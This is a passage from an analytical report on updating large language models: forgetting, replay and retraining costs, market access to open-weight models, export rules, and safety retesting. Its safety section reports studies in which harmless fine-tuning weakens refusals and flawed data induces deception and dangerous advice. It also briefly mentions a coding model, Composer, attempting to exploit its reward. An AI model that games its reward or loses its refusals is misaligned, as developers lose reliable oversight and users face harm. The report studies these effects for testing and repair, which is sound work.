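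| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
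| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, while examples from another source, even correct ones, can pull the model towards answers it would rarely have given. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that training also fits the style of the examples, which can disturb what the model had learned about their content.

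Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a way to predict how much a model will forget. They compare the old and new models' answers to prompts from the new task using the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p_old/p_new) over the old model's answers and is zero if the two models behave identically. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image classifier and 71% in language models. In the toy classifier, the size of the change in the weights accounted for at most 58%. The divergence is a convenient warning sign because an owner can calculate it without any old data.

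The relationship may not be reliable, however, since Chen's team found that it didn't always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits even when the divergence was no smaller, though the model also improved less on the new task.

The advantage of reinforcement learning also depends on what it is compared with. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on examples written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. That second Qwen model even beat the reinforcement-trained models on one difficult science test. Harmon's team saw similar forgetting from both methods in published reasoning models. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) finds that, over a long sequence of tasks with images and text,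 models trained with reinforcement learning retained more overall but forgot a lot in the later stages, when the tasks changed sharply. A firm's later rounds of reinforcement learning may therefore cause more forgetting than its first.

### Whether larger models forget less

Studies disagree about how a model's size affects forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that forgetting depends on spare capacity. They trained a model of 6 million parameters on English text and then on Spanish. After 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, it could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it had little spare capacity left, and learning Spanish made its English worse. Larger models that had reached the same pretraining error forgot less.

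If this argument holds for very large models, Kimi K2 should have plenty of spare capacity, because it was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or only about 15 per parameter. But the largest model in these experiments had only a few hundred million parameters, and nobody seems to have tested whether a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters count in the same way.

Results from larger models are less encouraging. Harmon's team found slightly less forgetting as size increased, and Thede's team found no consistent pattern up to 80 billion parameters. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found that forgetting increased with size. Training small adapters on 1,000 examples lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on general tests by 9.3 points and a 14-billion-parameter model's by 20.9,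 which left the larger model slightly worse than the smaller one had been before training. The researchers chose their learning rate on a 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, so it may have been too high for the largest. Even so, a team can't rely on size to protect its model from forgetting.

### The price of replay

Riemer's experiment also gives the clearest account of the tradeoffs in protecting a model from forgetting. The team trained models of four sizes on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. They measured the gain by how closely the model's answers resembled the reference answers, and the loss by its average score on six general tests. They then tried two remedies, separately and together.

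The first was replay, for which the team used web text from a public collection because developers rarely publish their pretraining data. Adding ρ old examples for each new one multiplies the computation by 1 + ρ, if the examples are equally long. The second was a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model, which pushes the new version's answers toward the original's.

To calculate the penalty, the chips must also run the original model on the same text. With an adapter, they can do so by switching it off, so no second copy has to fit in memory. Riemer's team expects this to take little computation too, but the adapter changes the inputs to every later layer, so the original model needs its own forward pass. Training an adapter takes about 4N FLOP per token by the count used earlier, and the extra pass adds 2N, a 50% increase. The last column below applies these multipliers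 to training an adapter for Kimi K3 on 100 million new tokens, assuming that the penalty also covers the old text.

| Old examples per new one | Penalty β | Points lost on general tests | Points gained on new task | Chip rent for K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | $87 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | $130 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | $130 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 | $173 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 | $260 |
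| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 | $260 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 | $520 |

Mixing in one old example for each new one, with a weak penalty, prevents more than four fifths of the loss without slowing the learning. This triples the computation, which still costs only $260. At Fireworks' list price, the extra 100 million tokens would add $3,255. Tripling the number of old examples doubles the rental cost again and prevents less than one more point of loss.

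The choice of old text affects how much the model forgets. When Marek's team taught Llama 3.2 1B a hardware description language, ordinary training on another developer's pretraining data made the forgetting worse, perhaps because the model was learning two unfamiliar kinds of text. Applying the penalty to the same data almost eliminated forgetting. Replay text written by the model itself worked just as well. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced passages resembling its pretraining data. Generating ten million such tokens with Kimi K2.6 would cost about $55 on Tinker. Riemer's team had also tried generated text, but couldn't get enough variety from it to help much.

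Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting, but in Marek's experiments, halving the rate roughly doubled the training steps needed. Replay let the small models learn at a high rate without much forgetting, so the steps it saves can offset some of its cost.

### Weight penalties, separate adapters and merging

Some methods penalize changes to the weights, especially the weights that matter most for old tasks. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that applying such a penalty to an adapter preserved about four points of performance in the old field. This takes little extra memory for an adapter, but full fine-tuning of K3 would need another 11 TB to store each weight's old value and a measure of its importance, at 2 bytes each.

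A firm can instead train a separate adapter for each task, so that a new one can't overwrite the others. This mostly adds the storage and loading time described earlier, but it also requires a way to choose the adapter for each request. Separate adapters don't combine their skills, and each can still weaken the model's other abilities while it is in use.

Merging takes a weighted average of the old and new weights and needs almost no computation. In Thede's experiments, giving the old weights a larger share preserved more of the old abilities but less of the new skill, and lowering the adapter rank had the same trade-off. Harmon's team also concluded that merging doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. Each mixture is a different model, so most of the cost comes from testing enough of them to find an acceptable one.

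### New facts are harder to add safely

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's behaviour with little damage, but it can't reward the name of a new minister if the model never guesses it. A firm that wants to add facts therefore usually has to train on text or examples, which does more damage. Facts also take up more capacity than a change of tone, and the Gemini experiment described earlier showed that a model may retain few facts from articles.

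A newer method trains on written examples but keeps some of the benefit of reinforcement learning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy distillation with one model as both teacher and student, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5. In the paper's version, the teacher gets the question and an expert's answer, while the student gets only the question. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when given the expert's answers, so the teacher could do better than the student.

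The researchers trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With ordinary supervised training, each skill declined once training on the next began, but with self-distillation the model kept all three. To teach the model new facts, they expanded about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 into questions and answers five times as long. They report that the model learned these facts more accurately and forgot less with self-distillation than with supervised training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related method that taught a model programming with a better balance of gains and losses than GRPO.

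Self-distillation costs more than supervised training because the model has to write an answer to every question. For the earlier example of 10,000 tasks on Kimi K2, generating one attempt per task would cost about $13 to $100, grading the attempts with the teacher $7, and training on them $20. The total is two to six times the cost of supervised training, but far less than the cost of reinforcement learning with 32 attempts.

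### Stacking updates or starting again

In *TiC-LM*, the longest test of successive updates, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 3 billion parameters on web pages from May 2013 and then updated them with each of the next 113 monthly collections, up to July 2024. They also trained a new model from scratch about every two years for comparison. Without replay of older text, the updated models forgot the older pages after a few years, and those updated with methods that only changed the learning rate or penalized changes to the model stopped improving. When half of each month's training text came from earlier months and the learning rate fell over time, the updated model nearly matched the models trained from scratch with 2.6 times less computation.

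Some forgetting is useful when the old information is wrong. Replay improved results on mathematics and on NumPy, a stable programming library, but worsened them on PyTorch, which changes quickly.

A firm that fine-tunes an existing model can train each update on top of the last, or retrain from the same base on all its data so far. Suppose it adds 100 million tokens to K3 every month for two years, at $130 per update, and each training run destroys 2% of the remaining old abilities, or 0.2% with an equal amount of replay data. These rates are invented, but a tenfold reduction is within the range of the experiments above.

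| Policy | Chip rent over two years | Old abilities left |
|---|---|---|
| Stack every update | $3,120 | 62% after two years |
| Stack with replay | $6,240 | 95% after two years |
| Retrain from the base every month | $39,000 | 98% |
| Retrain every six months, stack in between | $10,400 | 89 to 98% |

Retraining costs more because the twenty-fourth update has to repeat the training for the previous 23. The model would probably lose more than 2% by then, since Biderman's team found that forgetting gets worse with longer training. Still, $39,000 is small compared with the cost of 24 rounds of testing at the $45,000 assumed earlier. A firm with small supervised updates can therefore afford to retrain from the base every time on its own cluster, although the same training would cost nearly $1 million at Fireworks' prices.

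Retraining also stops mistakes from accumulating. If one month's data contained wrong answers, the firm can delete them, and the next version will never be trained on them. With a stacked model, the firm has to train the mistakes away, which may do further damage. Live reinforcement learning makes this worse because each version produces the training data for the next, so an exploit like those Cursor found can reinforce itself.

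Large reinforcement learning projects can't restart as freely, because the new model has to make its attempts again. Cursor builds each of its five-hour updates on the last, but it trained Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, which cost perhaps $35 million in computing.

Moving to a new base model removes the accumulated damage and brings newer facts and stronger general abilities. In the example, training a new base model of K3's size on both years of data would cost another $3,120 in chip rent. The firm would also have to find new training settings and repeat all its tests. It can do this only if it has kept the data.

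## Who is able to update which models

Almost any firm can now afford to train an adapter for a trillion-parameter model, but the model's owner has to allow it. Owners of the strongest closed models allow outsiders little or no training. Firms that want a large update therefore usually start from an open-weight model, and the best of these come from a small number of companies, most of them Chinese.

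### Laboratories, large firms, small firms and individuals

The table groups maintainers by what they can do, using the cost estimates from earlier sections. The last column gives the chip rental or service fees for training one version, excluding the costs of staff, data and testing.

| Maintainer | Models within reach | Updates within reach | Training cost of one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that holds the weights | Its own, at any size | Every kind, from any saved checkpoint | Up to tens of millions of dollars |
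| Large firm with a research team | Open-weight models of any size | Every kind, from the released checkpoint | $450,000 (Thomson Reuters) to perhaps $35 million (Cursor) |
| Small firm using a training service | Open-weight models up to 2.8 trillion parameters | Adapters, trained on examples or with modest reinforcement learning | $240 to $95,000 |
| University group or individual | Up to about 70 billion parameters on a few rented chips, and larger models through a service | Full fine-tuning of small models, adapters for large ones | $10 to a few thousand dollars |

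The laboratory that trained a model can restart from partway through pretraining, and it still has the original data, which helps prevent forgetting. Outsiders usually have to use other text, because companies that release weights rarely release the training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

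A large firm can download Kimi K3 and change every weight if it can rent about a hundred chips and pay people who know how to use them. Few companies go this far. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI applications. Voss argues that a tiny elite, such as Cursor and the coding company Cognition, trains models more than ever, while everyone else leaves the model unchanged and improves the prompts, tools and tests around it.

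A small firm can easily afford to train an adapter on written examples, even for K3. Reinforcement learning on K3 with 10,000 tasks costs the $95,000 shown in the table, so a small firm would probably have to choose fewer tasks or a smaller model. Most of these firms can't afford full fine-tuning of K3 because a private copy costs about $1.5 million a year to run. Adapters, which they can afford, are poorly suited to adding large amounts of new text.

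Universities do most of their work on small models. Nearly all the experiments on adapters and forgetting described earlier used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which one rented chip can handle. At the upper end of this group, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used 28 servers for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Assuming eight chips per server and $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $16,000 a day. An individual can have an AI agent improve a very small model on one narrow test for less than $60.

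Smaller models are less capable. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top model on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

Whether a customer can update a model depends on its developer as well as the customer's budget. A furniture shop can pay $1,600 to train an adapter for K3, but Thomson Reuters, with $40 million, couldn't download Claude Opus 4.8 and retrain it, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. New customers can no longer buy even the 41-cent training job from Jesson's test of OpenAI's service.

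### How OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service

OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023 with GPT-3.5. It later wrote that thousands of organizations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. In May 2026 it told customers it was closing the service in stages. The table lists those stages and the shutdown dates of the underlying models, taken from two versions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

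| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can't start new training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

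A fine-tuned OpenAI model stops working when OpenAI retires the base model it was built on. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that customers could train only versions of GPT-4.1 on examples, and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. The o4-mini models are no longer available. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on 6 January will be able to use it for about eight days.

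OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Sawers reports that OpenAI is adding no new models to its fine-tuning service, so customers won't be able to fine-tune Luna there. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, so a large customer might be able to keep a fine-tuned version running.

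OpenAI's stated reason is that fewer customers need fine-tuning. In an email quoted by Sawers, the company said newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This is plausible for a firm that only wanted its answers in a certain layout, but less convincing for behaviour that is hard to describe. In another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user says they fine-tune GPT-4.1 to create characters because prompts and retrieved documents don't give a consistent personality.

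The cost to OpenAI may also have played a part. A provider has to keep every old base model loaded for the customers whose adapters still depend on it, and the fewer of these customers there are, the more each one costs to serve. OpenAI hasn't given this as a reason. However, Rinat Abdullin, founder of the consultancy BitGN, said on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users.

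### What other owners of closed models sell

Other companies still sell training on closed models. Sawers reports that, as of May 2026, Google offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini through its cloud service Vertex AI, and Anthropic offered it for Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Customers of both services can use the fine-tuned model but do not receive its weights, and the provider decides which versions they can train and for how long.

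Amazon goes further with its own Nova models. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced a service that lets customers start from early checkpoints from several stages of Nova's training and mix their own data with data selected by Amazon. A publisher could add its archive while the model is still learning general knowledge, and use Amazon's data to keep the model from forgetting other knowledge. This is close to what a laboratory can do with its own model. Customers can also run reinforcement learning using scores from their own software. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) lists Booking.com, Reddit and Sony among the early customers.

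SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025) reports that Amazon told CNBC Nova Forge costs $100,000 a year. That would pay for training K3 on about 3 billion tokens at Fireworks' list price, or for running a private copy of K3 for 24 days. The fee covers only access. Customers also supply the data and computing, according to AllMind AI's *Amazon to let cloud clients customize AI models midway through training*.

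A fine-tuned model can be cheap to run. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list gives the same on-demand price for custom Nova models as for the ordinary ones, so customers don't have to pay for idle chips where on-demand use is available.

But a Nova Forge customer can't take the custom model elsewhere. It runs as a private service on Bedrock, and Info-Tech Research Group found no option for exporting the weights in Amazon's documentation. The customer also depends on the quality of Nova itself. At launch, VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge AWS gives companies a path* described the custom models as versions of Nova 2 Lite, one of the smaller models in the family. Nova Forge gives customers unusually deep access to a closed model, but if Amazon ended the service, they would be in the same position as OpenAI's customers.

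### How much work runs on open-weight models

Open-weight models have gone from a small share of use to a majority on at least one large service, Vercel's gateway, through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives Vercel's monthly figures for August, and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) gives those for earlier months.

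| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Open-weight models' share of tokens has since passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Their share of spending is much lower because they are cheap. In August, a token from a closed model cost 7.8 times as much on average. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone took 64% of all spending on the gateway that month. Customers evidently still pay for closed models when the work is hard enough.

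Vercel's customers aren't typical of all businesses. They are developers who chose a service that lets them change models by editing one line, and a few heavy users can change the token shares a lot. Among companies that buy AI through the payments firm Ramp, only 6.1% paid for a platform that serves open models in July, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). But Vercel's July shares count only four companies that serve their own open models, so they leave out Alibaba's Qwen and any models that firms run on their own machines.

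None of these figures is a count of fine-tuned models, and most of the tokens probably come from models that customers use as released. But the figures show that developers trust open-weight models with real work, which is the first thing a firm would want to know before building on one.

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla, citing Epoch AI's index of model capability, put the average gap at 8 points, or about four months, in September 2026. The gap varies by task. K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. In professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 was 92 rating points ahead of K3, which means graders would prefer its answer about 63% of the time. Thomson Reuters' results suggest that fine-tuning can close part of a gap like this in one field.

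### What the licences allow

*Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) notes that open-weight models have various licences, some of which restrict commercial use.

Kimi K2.5 is released under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software almost freely, but with one added condition. A product that uses the model or anything derived from it must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. This would not affect a small business such as a furniture shop. Cursor's revenue was about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold, when it launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. Moonshot said afterwards that Cursor was using the model under an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks, which suggests that a large firm can also negotiate separate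 terms.

Some very large models come with fewer conditions. Thinking Machines released a 975-billion-parameter model called Inkling in July under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no revenue or user threshold, according to Tunguz (2026). A developer can choose a different licence for every release, so a firm still needs to reread the terms each time it changes its base model. Under a permissive licence like this one, the firm can normally keep using the weights it already has, even if the next version has stricter terms.

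### The case that control is spreading

Low prices and downloadable weights let many more people change how a model behaves. A firm that has downloaded a model can retrain it for as long as it likes, and the developer can't switch the model off. Tinker, Fireworks and Together AI all train open-weight models, so a customer can take its data to another service if one raises its prices or drops a base model.

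The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Stanford count of more than 5 million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 3 million, according to Gillin.

Some of these maintainers serve people whom no large company would serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, so anyone who updates the model can replay the original data, as a laboratory can with its own models.

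Counting projects overstates how many people maintain a model, because publishing a version once takes much less work than keeping it up to date. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and updates, and 18% named fine-tuning. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Large companies had no more success with open models than small companies did, so Mozilla blames poor tools more than small budgets. If Mozilla is right, better services and AI agents could increase the number of active maintainers even if chips stay expensive.

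### The case that a few suppliers are in charge

Fine-tuning lets more people control how a model behaves, but most of the model's ability still comes from its base model, and few companies can make a good one. In July, DeepSeek's models alone handled about a quarter of all tokens on Vercel's gateway, or roughly 70% of those from open-weight models. Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, another gateway, had open weights in August, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla.

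A maintainer needs new base models regularly. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that models on Vercel's gateway now have a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Customers who use a model as released can switch in minutes, but a firm that has to fine-tune each new base will tend to stay on an old one longer.

Developers could also stop releasing weights. A firm could keep using the last model it downloaded, but it would fall behind. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so after a year without new open models, the average gap of 8 points would grow to about 22. Fine-tuning might close the gap in a narrow field, but probably not in general ability.

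The businesses between the developer and the maintainer are becoming more concentrated too. Gillin reports that Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion and that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion. Nvidia already sold the chips that most maintainers rent, and it also develops training software and the Nemotron models. Zeus Kerravala, an analyst Gillin quotes, says that most companies evaluate, fine-tune and deploy open models through Hugging Face. Teams could still get the same weights from other sites, so Nvidia couldn't easily cut them off, but it could make its own models and chips the easiest to use.

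A firm that uses a closed model depends more heavily on its provider. In June, an export-control measure took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. After it returned on 1 July, its volume on Vercel's gateway recovered to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it. The earlier customers had evidently moved to other models. A firm with downloaded weights and its own chips could have kept using its model during such a suspension.

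A maintainer with the weights, the data and a set of tests can keep updating a model for months without anyone's permission. Over several years, though, the maintainer depends on somebody else releasing a better base model.

### Export rules and the supply of base models

Governments can affect that supply by controlling access to chips. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centers need a licence for advanced AI chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, says it wants to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by renting the same chips in other countries (BIS, 2026).

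In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened a related restriction. The agency now reviews exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The H200 is older than the B300 chips that Applied Compute uses to train K3.

The November rule also affects maintainers outside China. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. A Brazilian university that wants to buy its own server now needs permission, while an American company's office in the same city may not need it. The university could still use a training service in another country.

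The rule may matter most to people who have never rented chips in Asia, because it could slow the release of new base models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Licences or other suppliers might prevent the delay.

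Slower releases would have one advantage for maintainers, who would have longer to recover the cost of each fine-tuned version. That helps only if rival models slow down too. If closed models kept improving at the same rate, customers would leave the fine-tuned model for a better one even if Moonshot released models less often.

China could restrict the supply as well. In July, the Sinica Podcast discussed reports that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, about tighter export controls, which could include limits on sending model weights abroad. Such limits wouldn't affect copies people have already downloaded, but they could keep the next version inside China.

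American politicians object to US companies depending on Chinese models at all. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report of 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as users of Chinese models, call the trend a security risk, and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. None of these recommendations is law, and Mozilla notes that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

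If Congress adopted the proposal, Thomson Reuters would probably have to keep its Qwen-based model out of federal work or rebuild it on an American one. Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling are both larger than the Qwen model it started from, so either would be large enough to replace it. By the earlier estimates, the switch would cost about $7 million for three months of staff and chips.

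## Safety tests and legal duties after each update

Safety test results apply only to the checkpoint tested. Even a small, seemingly harmless update can weaken a model's refusals or change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, and a thorough retest can cost hundreds of times as much as the chip time for the update. The EU's rule on modified models is based mainly on the amount of computation, so it excludes nearly all of these updates.

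### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this training survives ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the 138 versions were adapters trained on just 1,600 examples.

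The effect depended on the type of data. With adapters on the seven dense models, three general collections of instructions and answers raised the share by a median of 15 to 22 points. Mathematics problems and medical questions usually had little effect, but the mathematics problems raised the share by 23 to 35 points in one model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that training on the same mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in Llama 3.1 8B, a model Cao's team had found unaffected. A firm therefore can't assume that a narrow, technical dataset is safe.

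Full fine-tuning weakened safety more than adapters did. Two models that had answered 0.7% and 3.1% of harmful requests answered between 41% and 84% afterwards. The only mixture-of-experts model in the study answered at most 22%, but it had just 30 billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence about models the size of Kimi K2.

Chance also affects how safe a model is after fine-tuning. When Cao's team repeated the same training with a different random seed, the share of harmful requests answered typically differed by 5 percentage points, and once by 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) therefore recommends several rounds of training and testing to estimate the risk reliably, while acknowledging the cost. Repeated runs show how risky a training setup is, but a firm still has to test the checkpoint it releases. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues,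 2026) argues that whoever did the fine-tuning usually has to do this testing, because the damage is in their version and not in the original model.

### Changes outside the trained task

Fine-tuning can also affect behaviour unrelated to refusals. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on code made a model better at programming but increased its stereotype bias. Training on medical questions lowered its score on a test of truthfulness.

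Bad training data can do much more damage. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets chosen to cause such problems, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. If r is the share of bad answers before training and r' the share afterwards, their measure is

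Δ = (r' − r)/(1 − r).

The score is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if every answer became bad. The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to model size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.306 and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.217.

The researchers also trained the models on the same questions with good answers, and the measure stayed near zero. Checking the answers in the training data should therefore prevent much of this damage. The result seems to conflict with Cao's, but Domingues's team used a twentieth of the learning rate, which may explain the difference. But *Position* (2026) reports that after training on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, 4.5% and 5.9% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned.

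### What a retest costs

There seems to be no published price for a full safety evaluation, but the size of published tests allows a rough estimate. Domingues's benchmark has 3,202 test items, and the model answers each open-ended one ten times. If Kimi K3 gave ten 500-token answers to every item, it would write 16 million tokens, which would cost $240 at Fireworks' price. Two other models grade each answer. If they cost as much as K3 and read 1,000 tokens per answer, the whole test would cost about $450.

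Expert review costs far more. In the Thomson Reuters project, experts rated more than 3,000 conversations. At 15 minutes each and $100 an hour, that would take 750 hours and cost $75,000. They judged general quality, but a safety review of the same size would need similar labour.

| Work on Kimi K3 | Estimated cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 100 million tokens (chip rent) | $130 | Minutes, plus loading and saving |
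| One automated test of eight behaviours | $450 | Hours |
| Five rounds of training and automated testing | $2,900 | A few days |
| Expert review of 3,000 conversations | $75,000 | Two weeks for ten people |

The expert review costs nearly 600 times the chip rent and 23 times the $3,255 Fireworks would charge for training. It is also too slow for a model that changes daily. In two weeks, a developer working at Cursor's fastest pace could release 67 newer checkpoints, so the experts would always be reviewing a version no longer in use.

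### Cheaper ways to test

A developer can save the expensive tests for the updates that most need them. It can run every update through a regression suite, a fixed set of automated tests that shows whether the new version has become worse at anything. Cursor, which releases a new version every five hours, does this before each release. The developer can then release the new version to a small share of users and watch for problems before releasing it to everyone else. Experts review the model only after a large change or at fixed intervals.

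A firm that updates K3 every week would pay $3.9 million a year for a full expert review of each update. Weekly automated tests with an expert review every three months would cost about $320,000 a year.

The suite has to measure several behaviours separately. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on a widely used set of eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on the researchers' own measure. The *SafeTune* software averages refusals over seven tests, but it separately counts refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, because otherwise a model that refused everything would appear perfectly safe.

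Developers should compare each new version with the original release as well as with the previous version. Suppose a model answers 3% of harmful requests, and each weekly update raises that rate by half a percentage point. With 400 test requests, the margin of error when comparing two versions is more than two points, so each update would probably pass a comparison with the previous version. After a year the model would answer 29% of harmful requests. A comparison with the original release would reveal the increase within a couple of months.

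It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to need a full retest. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), harmless multilingual training raised a measure of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points, while random weight changes of the same size had no detectable effect. Applying only a quarter of the trained change still raised the measure by 4 points, with no detectable loss on the model's task. A developer therefore can't rely on the size of the change, or on good results in the trained task, to show that an update is safe.

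### Faster repairs

Frequent updates also let a developer fix faults sooner. Jackson and colleagues say that each attempt by Composer to exploit its reward effectively becomes a bug report. If a fault takes a day to notice, a developer with a five-hour update cycle could release a correction on the second day, while one that waits for a two-week expert review would leave users with the fault for about 15 days.

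Going back to the previous checkpoint is even faster, but it helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault. A newly discovered way around a model's refusals may well work on older versions too.

Weakened refusals may be fairly easy to repair. Cao's team trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original models' internal activity. The classifiers worked just as well on all 138 fine-tuned versions, including those that answered most harmful requests. The models' internal activity apparently still differed between the two kinds of request, but the models were less likely to refuse. *SafeTune* includes methods that adjust a damaged model's weights in seconds, without further training, using safer reference copies.

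The repaired model is a new checkpoint, so it needs its own tests. If the known fault is serious, it may make sense to release the repair after automated tests and have experts review it later.

### The EU's one-third rule

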